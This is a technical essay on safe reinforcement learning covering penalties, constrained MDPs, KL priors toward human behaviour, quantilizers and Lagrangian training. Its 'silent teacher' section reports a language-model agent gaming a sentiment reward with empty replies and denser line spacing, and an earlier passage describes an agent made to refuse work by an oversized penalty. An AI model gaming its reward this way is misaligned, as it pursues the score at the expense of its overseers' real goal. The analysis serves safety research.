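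Their example is a monitoring robot with three locations, $R_0$, $R_1$ and $R_2$. From $R_0$ it must move to $R_1$ or $R_2$, and from either of those it can stay or return to $R_0$. The task is to spend at least a third of the time at each of $R_1$ and $R_2$, and otherwise as much time as possible at $R_0$. Choosing between the two available actions with equal probability solves the task, because the robot then spends a third of its time at each location.

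The two requirements can be replaced with bonuses $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ for each step spent at $R_1$ and $R_2$, alongside a reward of 1 for each step at $R_0$. If both bonuses are below 1, the best policy returns to $R_0$ as often as it can, which is half the time. If one bonus is above 1 and larger than the other, the best policy moves to that location and never leaves. If both are exactly 1, every location gives the same reward, so every policy is optimal, including one that never visits $R_2$. These are the correct bonuses, but they give a learning algorithm no reason to prefer a policy that meets the requirements. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues keep adjusting the bonuses while the robot works, which makes it switch between policies and meet the requirements on average over time.

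### Why the best policy depends on the start

In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Csaba Szepesvári calls the idea that solving the penalised problem with the optimal penalty weight also solves the constrained problem the "scalarization fallacy". The penalised problem is an ordinary MDP, so it always has an optimal policy that is deterministic. If every deterministic policy is suboptimal in the constrained MDP, a solver that returns one gives a wrong answer.

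He compares the situation to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob plays each move a third of the time, all of Alice's strategies break even, but any strategy other than the uniform one gives Bob a reason to change his. At the fork, imagine that Bob sets the penalty weight and wants to reduce the agent's penalized total. Bob would raise the weight above 4 against "always short" and lower it against "always long". The total stays at 7 for every weight only when $p=0.25$.

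His two-state example shows how little the penalty determines. In the left state, the agent can stay for a reward of 0 or move right for a reward of 1. In the right state, it can only stay, for a reward of 1. A second reward is the same except that moving right earns −1. The constraint is that the expected second reward must be at least 0. For simplicity, the discount factor is 0, so only the first step counts.

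Let $\beta$ be the probability that the agent starts on the left and $p$ the probability that it stays when it is there. The expected rewards are

$$V_0=\beta(1-p)+(1-\beta)=1-\beta p,\qquad V_1=-\beta(1-p)+(1-\beta)=1-2\beta+\beta p.$$

The constraint $V_1\ge0$ requires $p\ge(2\beta-1)/\beta$. Since $V_0$ falls as $p$ rises, the best choice is the smallest allowed $p$, which is 0 for $\beta\le0.5$ and $(2\beta-1)/\beta$ above that. If 60% of episodes start on the left, the agent should stay there a third of the time. At 75% it should stay two thirds of the time, and at 100% it should always stay.

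This dependence arises because episodes that start on the right earn a surplus of the second reward, which offsets moves from the left. As more episodes start on the left, the surplus shrinks and is spread over more of them. So no stationary policy in this example is best for every $\beta$.

For any $\beta$ between 0.5 and 1, the penalized reward for moving right is $1-\lambda$, which ties with staying when $\lambda=1$. A penalty of 1 therefore goes with every mixture from almost never staying to almost always staying. To choose the right mixture, a designer who knew the penalty exactly would still need to know where episodes start.

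A limit of zero isn't a total ban in this example, because the second reward can be positive and so offset a violation. With a cost that is never negative, such as a count of visits to forbidden states, nothing can offset a violation. A zero limit then bans visits in every episode, whatever the mix of starting states, and a penalty is much more likely to work.

### A penalty computed from the environment

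The case for penalties is strongest where the designer wants as few visits to forbidden states as possible. In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) ask how large the penalty has to be to ensure this for any task. They consider problems without discounting in which every episode ends in a terminal state, and some terminal states are unsafe. They call a policy safe if it minimises the probability of ending in an unsafe state from every starting point. Their method replaces the reward for entering an unsafe state with a low number, the penalty. All other rewards lie between $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$.

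The threshold combines two properties of the environment. The diameter $D$ is the largest expected number of steps to the end of an episode, over all starting states and all policies that are certain to finish. It limits how much reward can be at stake. The controllability $C$ measures how much the choice of policy affects safety:

$$C=\min_{\pi_1\neq\pi_2}\,\max_s\,\left|P_s^{\pi_1}(\text{safe end})-P_s^{\pi_2}(\text{safe end})\right|$$

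If two policies differ only slightly in how often they end safely, the penalty has to be large to make the difference matter. The threshold, which they call the Minmax penalty, is

$$\bar R=\min\left\{R_{\min},\;(R_{\min}-R_{\max})\frac{D}{C}\right\}.$$

They prove that, whatever the task reward, the optimal policy is safe if the reward at every unsafe state is below $\bar R$ and unsafe if it is above $\bar R$.

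The paper illustrates the threshold with a chain of four states in which every step earns −1. When the moves are deterministic, one action leads straight to an unsafe state, and the other reaches the goal in two steps. With a reward of −1 at the unsafe state, the agent prefers to go there, because ending the episode early saves a step. Here $R_{\min}=-1$, $R_{\max}=0$, $D=2$ and $C=1$, so the threshold is −2, and any lower reward at the unsafe state makes the agent take the safe route.

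But the claim about rewards above the threshold fails for other tasks in the same chain. If the two steps of the safe route earn 0 instead of −1, the bounds on the rewards, the diameter and the controllability stay the same, so the threshold is still −2. A reward of −1 at the unsafe state is above this threshold, so by the theorem the optimal policy should be unsafe. Yet the safe route earns 0 and the unsafe one −1, so the agent stays safe. The claim can therefore hold at most for the worst task reward, and a penalty milder than the threshold may fail on one task but work on another.

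The definition of $C$ is also too strict if taken literally. If two different policies are equally safe, the minimum is 0 and the formula divides by zero. This happens in any building with two safe corridors. It even happens in the four-state chain, because both actions have the same effect in one of the states. Nangue Tasse and colleagues leave out policies that differ only in that state.

Later versions make weaker claims. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2024), in a workshop poster for *ROSARL*, define the Minmax penalty as the smallest one that works regardless of the task rewards, and use the diameter and controllability only to bound it from below and above. They also report that estimating it accurately is NP-hard. Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues (2026), in *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL*, focus on the practical rule and emphasise its simplicity.

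That rule has hardly changed since 2023. As the agent learns, it tracks the lowest and highest state values it has estimated, and whenever it enters an unsafe state, its reward is the lowest minus the highest. This amounts to assuming $C=1$. If the agent's moves sometimes go wrong, accidents lower its value estimates, which increases the penalty.

At the fork, the rule would set a penalty of about 10, because the forbidden state is worth the reward of 10 that it leads to. If the short route's reward rose to 20, the penalty would rise to about 20, whereas a fixed penalty of 5 would no longer keep the agent out. The 2023 theorem doesn't cover the fork, because the forbidden state there doesn't end the episode. The rule bans the forbidden state entirely, which gives a return of 6, and it has no setting that would produce the quarter mixture. It also starts from a penalty of zero, so the agent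 is likely to enter forbidden states before it learns to avoid them.

### Results, and the cost of a large penalty

Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested penalties in a gridworld where an agent had to reach a goal without falling into lava. The agent received 1 for reaching the goal and −0.1 per step, and a quarter of the time a random action replaced the one it chose. The researchers compared fixed rewards for the lava between 0 and −5, over 10,000 episodes and 70 runs. Small penalties produced unsafe policies, and large ones slowed learning. A learned penalty balanced safety and learning speed well. It grew when random actions were more frequent, but the failure rate also rose, which was unavoidable because the agent started next to the lava.

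A harder test used a simulated robot in Safety Gym that has to reach goals among hazards, with the task changed so that any collision ended the episode with a reward of −1. The experiment compared a standard trust region algorithm, the same algorithm with an adjustable weight on the cost signal, constrained policy optimization, and the standard algorithm with the learned penalty. Over 10 runs, the learned penalty greatly reduced the failure rate but also lowered the return. The other three methods earned high returns but collided often.

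This is good evidence that a learned penalty can beat constrained methods when the goal is no collisions at all, but the set-up was hard on the constrained methods. They ran with a limit of 0, the best setting the experimenters found, where no policy has a margin and the usual guarantees lapse. (The experimenters also tried 25, the limit from the original benchmark, which can't bind if the first collision ends the episode.)

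Ending the episode also removes much of the incentive to collide, since the robot gets no reward afterwards. *MOPA*, another proposal for safe reinforcement learning, uses this effect in an MDP that terminates early and has the same optimal value function as its constrained counterpart. At the fork, ending the episode at the first visit gives a return of 6, the same as a total ban but less than the 7 that an average limit of 0.25 allows. Termination alone can also encourage violations where every step has a negative reward, as in the four-state chain.

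A large penalty can slow learning because it makes the value of each trip vary more. Suppose the agent slips into the forbidden state on 1% of its trips along the long route and still earns the 6. With a penalty of 1,000, most trips are worth 6 and a few are worth −994. The standard deviation is about 99.5, so the agent needs roughly 10,000 trips to estimate the route's average value to within 1. With a penalty of 5, the standard deviation is about 0.5, and one trip is enough.

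An agent that did learn the correct values might then refuse to work. If it can stay at home and earn 0, a large enough penalty makes that the best policy. With a penalty of $\lambda$, the long route is worth $6-0.01\lambda$, which is negative when $\lambda$ is above 600. The penalty also has to exceed about 4.04 to keep the agent off the short route. Any value from 5 to 500 gives the intended behaviour. That range is wide, but a designer who picks a huge number to be safe will overshoot it.

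Nangue Tasse and colleagues acknowledge that their agents become very risk-averse, because the method treats all unsafe states as maximally bad. They suggest scaling the penalty by severity, since breaking a vase is less serious than hitting a baby. But someone would then have to choose the weights, which is the kind of choice the method was meant to avoid. Jiang and colleagues instead reduce the side effects by penalising only episodes that break the limit.

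### Can one reward express every goal?

The quarter mixture at the fork is a small counterexample to Sutton's reward hypothesis, if the hypothesis is read strictly to mean that some single reward over the given states and actions should make the desired policy the best one. Szepesvári concludes that combining the rewards isn't enough for problems with constraints on value, and that the hypothesis is limiting for such problems. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues go further, saying that formulations without constraints can't specify even simple tasks. They regard the monitoring robot as an ordinary case, which seems right, since patrols and inspections have requirements of this kind.

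Nangue Tasse and colleagues argue that designers should improve the reward function instead of adding a second signal and a new learning objective. Specifying a cost function can be as hard as specifying a reward, and a general agent can't rely on a person to write either one for each new environment. Their results support this view for one important goal, avoiding unsafe terminal states as far as possible, but don't address goals that allow a certain share of visits to those states.

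A defender of the hypothesis could also question whether anyone wants the quarter mixture. If a visit does harm worth 3, the agent should always take the short route, and if the harm is worth 5, it should never take it. A limit of 0.25 treats the 25th visit in 100 episodes as harmless and the 26th as unacceptable, which is an odd way to value harm. This argument is persuasive where the harm has a known price, such as fuel or wear on a machine. It is weaker where a regulation fixes the limit, or where people can agree on a tolerable accident rate but not on what an accident is worth.

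The disagreement narrows if the state can include more information. Suppose the state at the fork includes the episode number, and the penalty is 0 in every fourth episode and 5 in the others. The best policy then takes the short route in every fourth episode, which gives 0.25 visits per episode and a return of 7, with a single reward and no randomising. But the designer must already know the limit and the Lagrange multiplier to write that reward, and it fails like any other penalty of 5 when the short route starts to earn 20. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues do something similar more systematically, by adding the current multipliers to the state so that an ordinary algorithm can train the policy.

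Szepesvári accepts that many of the tools for single rewards carry over, as long as something keeps readjusting the weights. He sees this as a reason to understand the simpler problem thoroughly before working on more complex ones. The hypothesis therefore holds up quite well against his criticism as a research strategy, but it is a poor guide for a designer who has a limit to meet and a fixed set of states.

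### Conditions for a fixed penalty

Suppose the designer wants the fewest visits that any policy can achieve, $c_{\min}$, and let $J^*$ be the best return among policies that achieve it. In a finite MDP the duality gap is zero even without a margin, so there is a finite price $\lambda^*$ at which no policy's Lagrangian exceeds $J^*$. For any larger penalty $\lambda$ and any policy $\pi$,

$$J(\pi)-\lambda\left(J_C(\pi)-c_{\min}\right)\;\le\;J^*-(\lambda-\lambda^*)\left(J_C(\pi)-c_{\min}\right).$$

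The right side is below $J^*$ for every policy with more than the minimum number of visits, so no such policy can be optimal. The solver may return any optimal policy, because all of them are acceptable. At the fork, $\lambda^*=4$ and every penalty above 4 works.

The penalty has to exceed the most return that the agent could gain per extra visit, in any version of the task it might face. A penalty of 15 would cover a short route that earns up to 20. The designer also has to want the fewest possible visits. If accidents are unavoidable on every useful route, the agent minimizes visits by staying at home, and the designer has to choose a penalty inside a range, like the one from 4.04 to 600.

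A fixed penalty can also work for a limit above zero if some policy that doesn't randomise meets that limit exactly. If the original fork had a third route that earned 8 and crossed the forbidden state one time in four, a penalty of 5 would make that route worth 6.75, against 6 for the long route and 5 for the short one. Any penalty between about 2.7 and 8 would make it the best route, and it would meet the limit of 0.25 exactly.

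The third route is a corner of the Pareto frontier, which gives the best return at each expected number of visits. The frontier of the original fork is a straight line from 0 visits and a return of 6 to 1 visit and a return of 10, and a fixed penalty can reliably select only its ends. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* correctly concludes that the constrained and penalized problems trace the same frontier, but on a straight stretch the penalty doesn't determine which point the agent reaches.

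Large problems tend to have many corners, so some penalty will often bring the agent close to the limit. The designer has to find that penalty by trial and error, with a new training run for each attempt, and repeat the search when the reward changes. Methods that adjust the penalty during training automate the search.

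## When a prior over behaviour is enough

A fixed penalty works only on states that the designer has listed, and it has to exceed whatever the agent could gain by visiting them. A prior policy removes both requirements. The designer supplies a model of ordinary behaviour, such as how people drive, and penalises the trained policy for departing from it. An agent that stays close to careful drivers should avoid most of the places they avoid, including some that nobody thought to list.

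### The objective and its one-step solution

The usual measure of departure is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence. For a policy $\pi$ and a prior policy $\pi_0$ in a given state, it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_a\pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}.$$

With the natural logarithm, the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the policies are identical, grows when $\pi$ often picks actions that are rare under $\pi_0$, and is infinite if $\pi$ ever picks an action that $\pi_0$ never picks. De Cooman and Suykens (2024), in *A Dual Perspective of Reinforcement Learning for Imposing Policy Constraints*, write the training objective as

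$$\max_\pi\;J(\pi)-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t\gamma^t\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|s_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot|s_t)\big)\right],$$

where the weight $\alpha>0$ is the price of one nat. (Trust region methods also limit a KL divergence, but between one version of the policy and the next.)

For a single decision with reward $r(a)$, the solution has a simple form. Multiply each of the prior's probabilities by an exponential of the reward, and rescale so that they add up to 1:

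$$\pi^*(a)=\frac{\pi_0(a)\,e^{r(a)/\alpha}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_a\pi_0(a)\,e^{r(a)/\alpha}.$$

To see that this is optimal, take logarithms, which gives $r(a)=\alpha\ln\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi_0(a)}+\alpha\ln Z$. Substituting this for the reward in the objective leaves

$$\sum_a\pi(a)\,r(a)-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\alpha\ln Z-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the second is zero at $\pi=\pi^*$ and negative everywhere else, so $\pi^*$ is the only best policy. A small weight concentrates it on the action with the highest reward, and a large weight keeps it close to the prior.

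When there are several steps, the reward in the exponent is replaced by an action-value, which is the sum of future rewards minus future KL penalties. *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026) uses the advantage instead, which is equivalent because subtracting the state's value only changes the rescaling.

### A prior at the fork

In the invented two-route problem, the short route earns 10 and the long route 6, so the formula multiplies the prior's odds of taking the short route by $e^{4/\alpha}$. Suppose the prior takes the short route 5% of the time, which is odds of 1 to 19. The limit of 0.25 visits corresponds to odds of 1 to 3, so the multiplier must be $19/3\approx6.33$, which requires a weight of $\alpha=4/\ln(19/3)\approx2.17$. The trained policy then takes the short route a quarter of the time and earns 7, the best return under the limit.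 This mixture is the unique optimum with the prior, whereas a fixed penalty could only make it tie with all the others.

But the weight sets a trade-off between reward and staying close to the prior, so it needs retuning when the reward changes. If the reward for the short route rises to 20, the multiplier becomes $e^{14/2.17}\approx640$ and the retrained policy takes the short route about 97% of the time.

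| Prior's share of short routes | Trained share, short route earns 10 | Trained share, short route earns 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25% | 97% |
| 0.1% | 0.6% | 39% |
| One in a million | 0.0006% | 0.06% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

The weight is 2.17 in every row. In the last row the prior bans the short route whatever the reward, because any use of that route would make the KL penalty infinite. An engineer who wants a ban has to set the prior probability to exactly zero, since a very small probability works only while the rewards stay modest. Even a zero constrains only the agent's choices, so it does not stop the agent from entering the forbidden state by accident.

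Designers can also limit the KL divergence directly instead of setting a penalty coefficient on it. A policy that takes the short route 25% of the time has a KL divergence of 0.225 nats from the 5% prior. With that as the limit, the best policy stays at 25% whether the short route earns 10 or 20. Like a cost limit, this limit doesn't need to change when the reward does, but hardly anyone would guess that 0.225 nats means one visit in four episodes.

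The direction of the divergence matters too. Many methods use $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$, which penalises a policy for giving low probability to actions the prior takes. *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025) gives a practical reason for this choice, which is that a designer who has an expert's recorded actions but not the expert's policy can estimate the divergence in this direction but not in the other. At the fork, if the prior never takes the short route, the penalty in this direction is $-\alpha\ln(1-p)$, which is finite for every $p$ below 1. With a weight of 2.17, the best policy then takes the short route about 46% of the time, so giving that route zero probability in the prior no longer rules it out.

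### Where priors come from

The simplest prior is a hand-written rule. Maree and Omlin (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Your Way*, trained an agent on a 6×6 grid with prior probabilities of 0, 0.6 and 0.4 for turning left, going straight and turning right in every state. The trained agent never turned left, and reached a destination on its left by making a series of right turns. The penalty for departing from the prior was a squared difference instead of a KL divergence, so the zero discouraged left turns without strictly forbidding them. Writing the rule required no knowledge of the map, but for the same reason it discourages harmless left turns as much as dangerous ones.

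A prior can also come from experience on earlier tasks. In *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) trained a safety critic, which estimates how safe an action is, on one set of tasks and used it to constrain agents on new ones. In simulated navigation, four-legged walking and object handling with a robot hand, these agents had substantially fewer accidents, such as falls and dropped objects, than agents trained with standard methods or earlier safe-learning methods. This is only indirect evidence for prior policies, because the method transferred a critic rather than a policy.

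Most priors come from human demonstrations. In behavioural cloning, a network learns to predict the demonstrator's action in each situation, and the trained network serves as $\pi_0$. Achiam and colleagues bound the difference in expected cost between two policies in terms of the KL divergence between them. *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* uses this bound to argue that a policy close to an expert who respects the constraints will be nearly as feasible as the expert, but warns that small divergences can still lead to high costs.

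Cloned priors can also make learning slow and unstable and leave the agent with a poor policy, as Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) found in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*. This could happen when the clone is overconfident in a state that the demonstrations hardly covered and gives almost no probability to some good action. Under the formula, the penalty for taking that action then becomes enormous. Rudner and colleagues fixed the problem with non-parametric priors, a more flexible kind of model.

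None of this protects the agent early in training. A policy that starts out random is far from the prior, and the KL penalty pulls it closer only as learning proceeds. *Bayesian Controller Fusion* (2021) notes that KL-regularised training gives limited safety guarantees during this period, and suggests that the prior should directly influence the agent's exploratory actions.

### Human driving as a prior

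The clearest evidence that a learned prior can reduce visits to forbidden states comes from simulated driving. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, trained policies by self-play, where copies of one policy control all the road users. The reward was +1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road, so the experiment measures what a prior adds to an existing penalty on forbidden states.

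The researchers first cloned human drivers from between 10 minutes and 30 hours of recorded driving. They then froze each clone and trained new policies from scratch for 20 billion simulated steps, with a KL penalty in the reversed direction. In the main test, the policy controlled one car in each of 10,000 unfamiliar scenes, while everyone else replayed recorded human movements.

| Human data behind the prior | At-fault collisions | Off-road events |
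|---|---|---|
| No prior | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% |

Half an hour of data cut at-fault collisions by two thirds. The remaining collisions were also milder. The share of impacts above 15 mph was 23.3% for the self-play policy without a prior and 2.0% for one with a prior. However, off-road events roughly doubled. If collisions and off-road events are equally bad, 30 minutes of data only reduced their combined rate from 2.7% to 2.1%. The agent also took an average of 64 steps to finish an episode instead of 38.

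An earlier experiment showed a similar pattern. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, used 30 minutes of data and a reward with no explicit penalty for crashes. In unfamiliar scenes with replayed human drivers, collisions fell from 27.3% to 14.65%, but off-road events rose from 7.0% to 9.25%. They had reconstructed the human actions from recorded positions, and replaying those actions took the car off the road more than 12% of the time. The agents learned to ignore most of these errors, but some of the extra off-road driving probably came from the prior. *SoftCTRL* (2024) also reports that raising the KL term made a driving policy smoother but led to poor safety and many off-road events.

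The prior helped most with behaving as other drivers expect, which is hard to put in a reward. It hurt where the cloned behaviour was worse than what the agent would have learned from the reward alone. The replayed drivers in these tests don't react to the agent, so it is unclear how much of the gain would carry over to real roads. On the 200 most difficult scenes, policies with a prior had at-fault collision rates between 2.1% and 2.8%.

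### An imitator in a new situation

The driving agents stay close to a model that imitates human drivers, and that model can behave differently from the drivers themselves. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues argue in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (2024) that this difference can remove most of the protection.

Training an imitator makes $\mathrm{KL}(\text{human}\,\|\,\text{imitator})$ small, but safety needs a small $\mathrm{KL}(\text{agent}\,\|\,\text{human})$. Suppose a driver at the fork never takes the short route, and an imitator trained on a limited number of trips gives that route a probability of 0.5%. Then $\mathrm{KL}(\text{human}\,\|\,\text{imitator})$ is about 0.005 nats. If an agent copies the imitator exactly, $\mathrm{KL}(\text{agent}\,\|\,\text{imitator})$ is 0, but $\mathrm{KL}(\text{agent}\,\|\,\text{human})$ is infinite because the agent sometimes takes a route the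 driver never takes.

The paper's main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that uses Solomonoff induction. The imitator considers every computer program that could have produced the humans' actions, gives each program a starting weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, and updates the weights as data come in. After the training data end, an agent maximises some utility function, and its KL divergence from the imitator is added up over the rest of its life. The theorem states that whenever something happens for the first time, some policy gets arbitrarily close to the maximum utility from then on, with a small KL divergence from the imitator. This divergence is at most roughly the number of bits needed to describe the event, the utility function and one number that encodes the target value, plus a constant.

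The proof pairs each program that imitates humans with a slightly longer one that imitates humans until the new event happens and then maximises utility. Both programs make the same predictions until the event, so their relative weight depends only on their lengths, however much data there is. If the addition takes 30 bits, the longer programs keep at least about a billionth of the total weight. An agent that behaves like them therefore incurs a total penalty of at most 30 bits, or about 21 nats, however long it goes on maximising.

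The bound doesn't depend on how safe the humans were. More training data hardly helps either. The simplest event yet to occur takes longer to describe as data accumulates, but Cohen and colleagues prove that its description length grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. An agent can also keep imitating humans until a suitable event occurs.

The theorem makes strong assumptions. Nobody can run Solomonoff induction, and real imitators are neural networks that may rule out odd behaviour more firmly than the theory allows. Only a capable agent could find the near-optimal policy, and that policy is dangerous only if a flaw in the utility function makes harmful behaviour necessary for near-maximum scores. A KL limit below the bound would still work, but it would leave the agent little room to improve on the imitator.

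### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested the idea with Mixtral, an open language model, in a simulated conversation between a teacher and a student. Mixtral wrote the student's lines. The agent wrote the teacher's lines, with Mixtral as its prior, and earned a reward between 0 and 1 based on how positive an automatic sentiment classifier rated the student's replies. Each episode lasted 256 tokens (pieces of words).

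A fixed penalty per token failed because the reward outweighed it once the agent found a high-reward strategy, and a larger penalty stopped the agent from learning. This is the same problem as at the fork, where a weight of 2.17 gave 25% or 97% depending on the reward. The researchers therefore built a policy that can't exceed a total KL limit for the episode, and trained agents with limits of 10 and 20 nats.

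Many of the trained teachers' replies were empty. A silent student gets a neutral score of 0.5, and once both sides have fallen silent, Mixtral assigns high probability to further silence. Most of the agent's KL divergence therefore came from the first few replies. The 20-nat agents also switched from double to single line spacing, which fit more replies, and so more reward, into the episode. GPT-3.5, acting as a judge, preferred the untrained model's transcripts to those of the 10-nat agents 84.7% of the time, and to those of the 20-nat agents 88.7% of the time.

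A limit of 10 nats lets an agent make an event with a prior probability of 1 in 22,026 certain to happen, since $e^{10}\approx22{,}026$. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence. If they are right, the agent was further from human behaviour than its limit suggested. Lengthening the episode to 512 tokens with the same total limit left silence about as frequent at 10 nats and made it more frequent at 20, so a lower average divergence per token did not reduce it.

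This confirms the mechanism in one setting, where the harm was mild and an agent amplified a simple, unlikely pattern that the imitator hadn't ruled out. It doesn't confirm the theorem's link between near-maximum reward and simplicity, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, because silence would be simple whether or not it was rewarded.

### Asking for help, and some replies

Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator. It keeps a set of models that remain plausible given the data, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. These probabilities can add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability of asking a human for help. Suppose three plausible models of the driver give the short route at the fork probabilities of 0, 1% and 3%. The imitator then never takes the short route, takes the long route 97% of the time, and asks for help the other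 3%.

If the true human policy is among the plausible models, the pessimistic probabilities never exceed the human's. An agent within some KL limit of the pessimistic imitator is then within the same limit of the human, and it has zero probability of doing anything the human would never do. The sum over time of the cubed probability of asking for help is finite, so requests eventually become rare. But no one knows how to compute such an imitator for a large model. An ensemble of models might approximate it, although Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend one where mistakes could be catastrophic.

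In the LessWrong discussion *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one commenter objected that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do something its human model couldn't. Cohen and colleagues partly concede this, promising "decently-superhuman" performance at best. Another commenter thought that a designer who can extrapolate from past rewards to a new situation can probably extrapolate normal behaviour too. The reply was that rewards extend further, because people might reward a cure for malaria that involved steps no human would have thought of. That seems right, and it also explains why imitation is safer, since an agent can use unfamiliar steps to exploit an error in the reward.

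A third commenter compared the silent teacher to adversarial images, which fool a classifier through changes too small for people to notice, and suggested applying the KL penalty to summaries of a text as well as to single tokens. Work on the reward side has continued. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) trains language models on the lowest reward estimate in an ensemble and adds a KL penalty to a reference policy. This guards against errors in the reward but doesn't correct errors in the reference policy.

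### Quantilizers and other measures of closeness

A quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, ranks the prior's possible actions by return and samples from the top fraction $q$ of the prior's probability. At the fork, the prior gives the short route a 5% probability, so with $q=0.2$ the top fifth consists of that 5% and 15% from the long route. The quantilizer therefore takes the short route a quarter of the time, even if the route's reward rises to 20.

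A quantilizer makes no event more than $1/q$ times as likely as it is under the prior. With $q=0.2$, an event with a prior probability of 1 in 22,026 can reach at most 5 in 22,026, whereas a KL limit of 10 nats allows it to become certain. The same bound means the quantilizer improves only modestly on the prior. The bound also requires the quantilizer to choose whole courses of action at once, because ten separate decisions, each with a factor of 5, could multiply a probability by nearly 10 million.

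*Correlated Proxies* (2024) considers another measure, the chi-squared divergence, $\sum_a\pi(a)^2/\pi_0(a)-1$. Making the same rare event certain gives a KL divergence of 10 nats but a chi-squared divergence of about 22,000, so the penalty for amplifying rare behaviour quickly becomes too large. The paper also applies the penalty to the occupancy measure instead of the action probabilities. This is harder to implement, but it catches a policy that departs from the prior in a single action and ends up somewhere very different. Without such a penalty, policies in all of the paper's five environments scored well on the stated reward at the expense of the true goal.

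Cohen and colleagues found that total variation distance works much worse than KL. This distance is the largest difference in probability that two policies give to any event, so at the fork, a limit of 0.2 lets an agent take the short route 20% of the time even if the prior never does.

### Using a prior and a constraint together

A prior can make the agent much less likely to cross the unlisted seedling field on the third route, which earns 9. Under the cost limit alone, the best policy crossed the field three quarters of the time. Suppose local drivers cross it once in a thousand trips and take the short route 5% of the time. With their behaviour as the prior and a weight of 2.17, the trained policy crosses the field in about 0.3% of episodes.

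However, a prior can't distinguish a field of seedlings from a new, harmless bridge. If the third route were a bridge that local drivers rarely used, the agent would avoid it as strongly as it avoids the field, and would earn about 7 instead of 9.25. A constraint leaves the agent free to find better routes wherever the cost is zero, and a regulator can state its limit as a number that an inspector can check.

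The two combine easily. With a price $\lambda$ on cost, the one-step solution becomes

$$\pi^*(a)\propto\pi_0(a)\,e^{(r(a)-\lambda c(a))/\alpha}.$$

If the short route earns 20, a penalty of 10 brings the agent's use of it back down from 97% to about 25%, and the prior still keeps the agent off the seedlings. De Cooman and Suykens built a method that supports such combinations, including direct limits on how often a policy visits given states, by learning adjustments to the reward during training. Developers of chat models also combine a prior with a penalty in training.

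A positive prior and a finite penalty can't produce a total ban, though, because the exponential never reaches zero. At a weight of 2.17 and a penalty of 30, with the short route back at 10, the agent would still take that route about once in three million episodes. A total ban requires a zero in the prior or a component that blocks the action.

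## Training with an adjustable price on violations

Lagrangian training adjusts the penalty per unit of cost, $\lambda$, within a single run. It raises $\lambda$ while the agent's cost is above the limit and lowers it when the cost is below, so the designer doesn't have to find the right penalty by trial and error.

### The training loop

Training repeats four steps.

1. The agent follows its current policy for a batch of episodes, and the training program records the reward and cost of every step.
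2. The program averages the total cost per episode to get an estimate $\hat J_C$ of the policy's cost. It also fits two value functions, one to the rewards and one to the costs, and uses them to compute the advantages $A(s,a)$ and $A_C(s,a)$ of the agent's actions.
3. It updates the policy to make actions with a high combined advantage more likely:
$$\frac{A(s,a)-\lambda_k\,A_C(s,a)}{1+\lambda_k}$$
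4. It updates the price, with a step size $\eta$:
$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max\left(0,\;\lambda_k+\eta\,(\hat J_C-d)\right)$$

In the invented two-route problem, the short route has a reward advantage of +2 for the coin-flipping agent at the fork. Its cost advantage is +0.5, because it always visits the forbidden state and the coin-flipping policy visits it half the time. At a price of 3, the numerator is $2-1.5=0.5$, so the update shifts the policy towards the short route. At a price of 5, it is $2-2.5=-0.5$, so the update shifts the policy towards the long route.

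In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) divide the training objective by $1+\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the price on violations, because a large price would otherwise cause huge updates that destabilise learning. At a price of 99, reward therefore has a weight of only 1%.

An earlier method, reward-constrained policy optimization (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018), fits a single value function to the penalised reward $r-\lambda c$, which becomes inaccurate whenever the price $\lambda$ changes. Stooke and colleagues fit separate value functions for reward and cost so that the program can apply a new price immediately.

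PPO-Lagrangian applies the loop to proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that discourages large policy changes in a single update. The *Lagrangian Methods* documentation for OmniSafe, a software library for safe reinforcement learning, says the price can be added to almost any reinforcement learning algorithm. It also warns that results depend heavily on the starting price and the step size. If they are too high, the agent may earn little reward, and if they are too low, it may break the limit.

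Adjusting the price in small steps keeps it from jumping between extremes, as it could if the best price were computed directly in each round. For a fixed policy, the price that minimises the Lagrangian is zero if the cost is below the limit and as high as allowed if it is above, as Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

### A price that never settles

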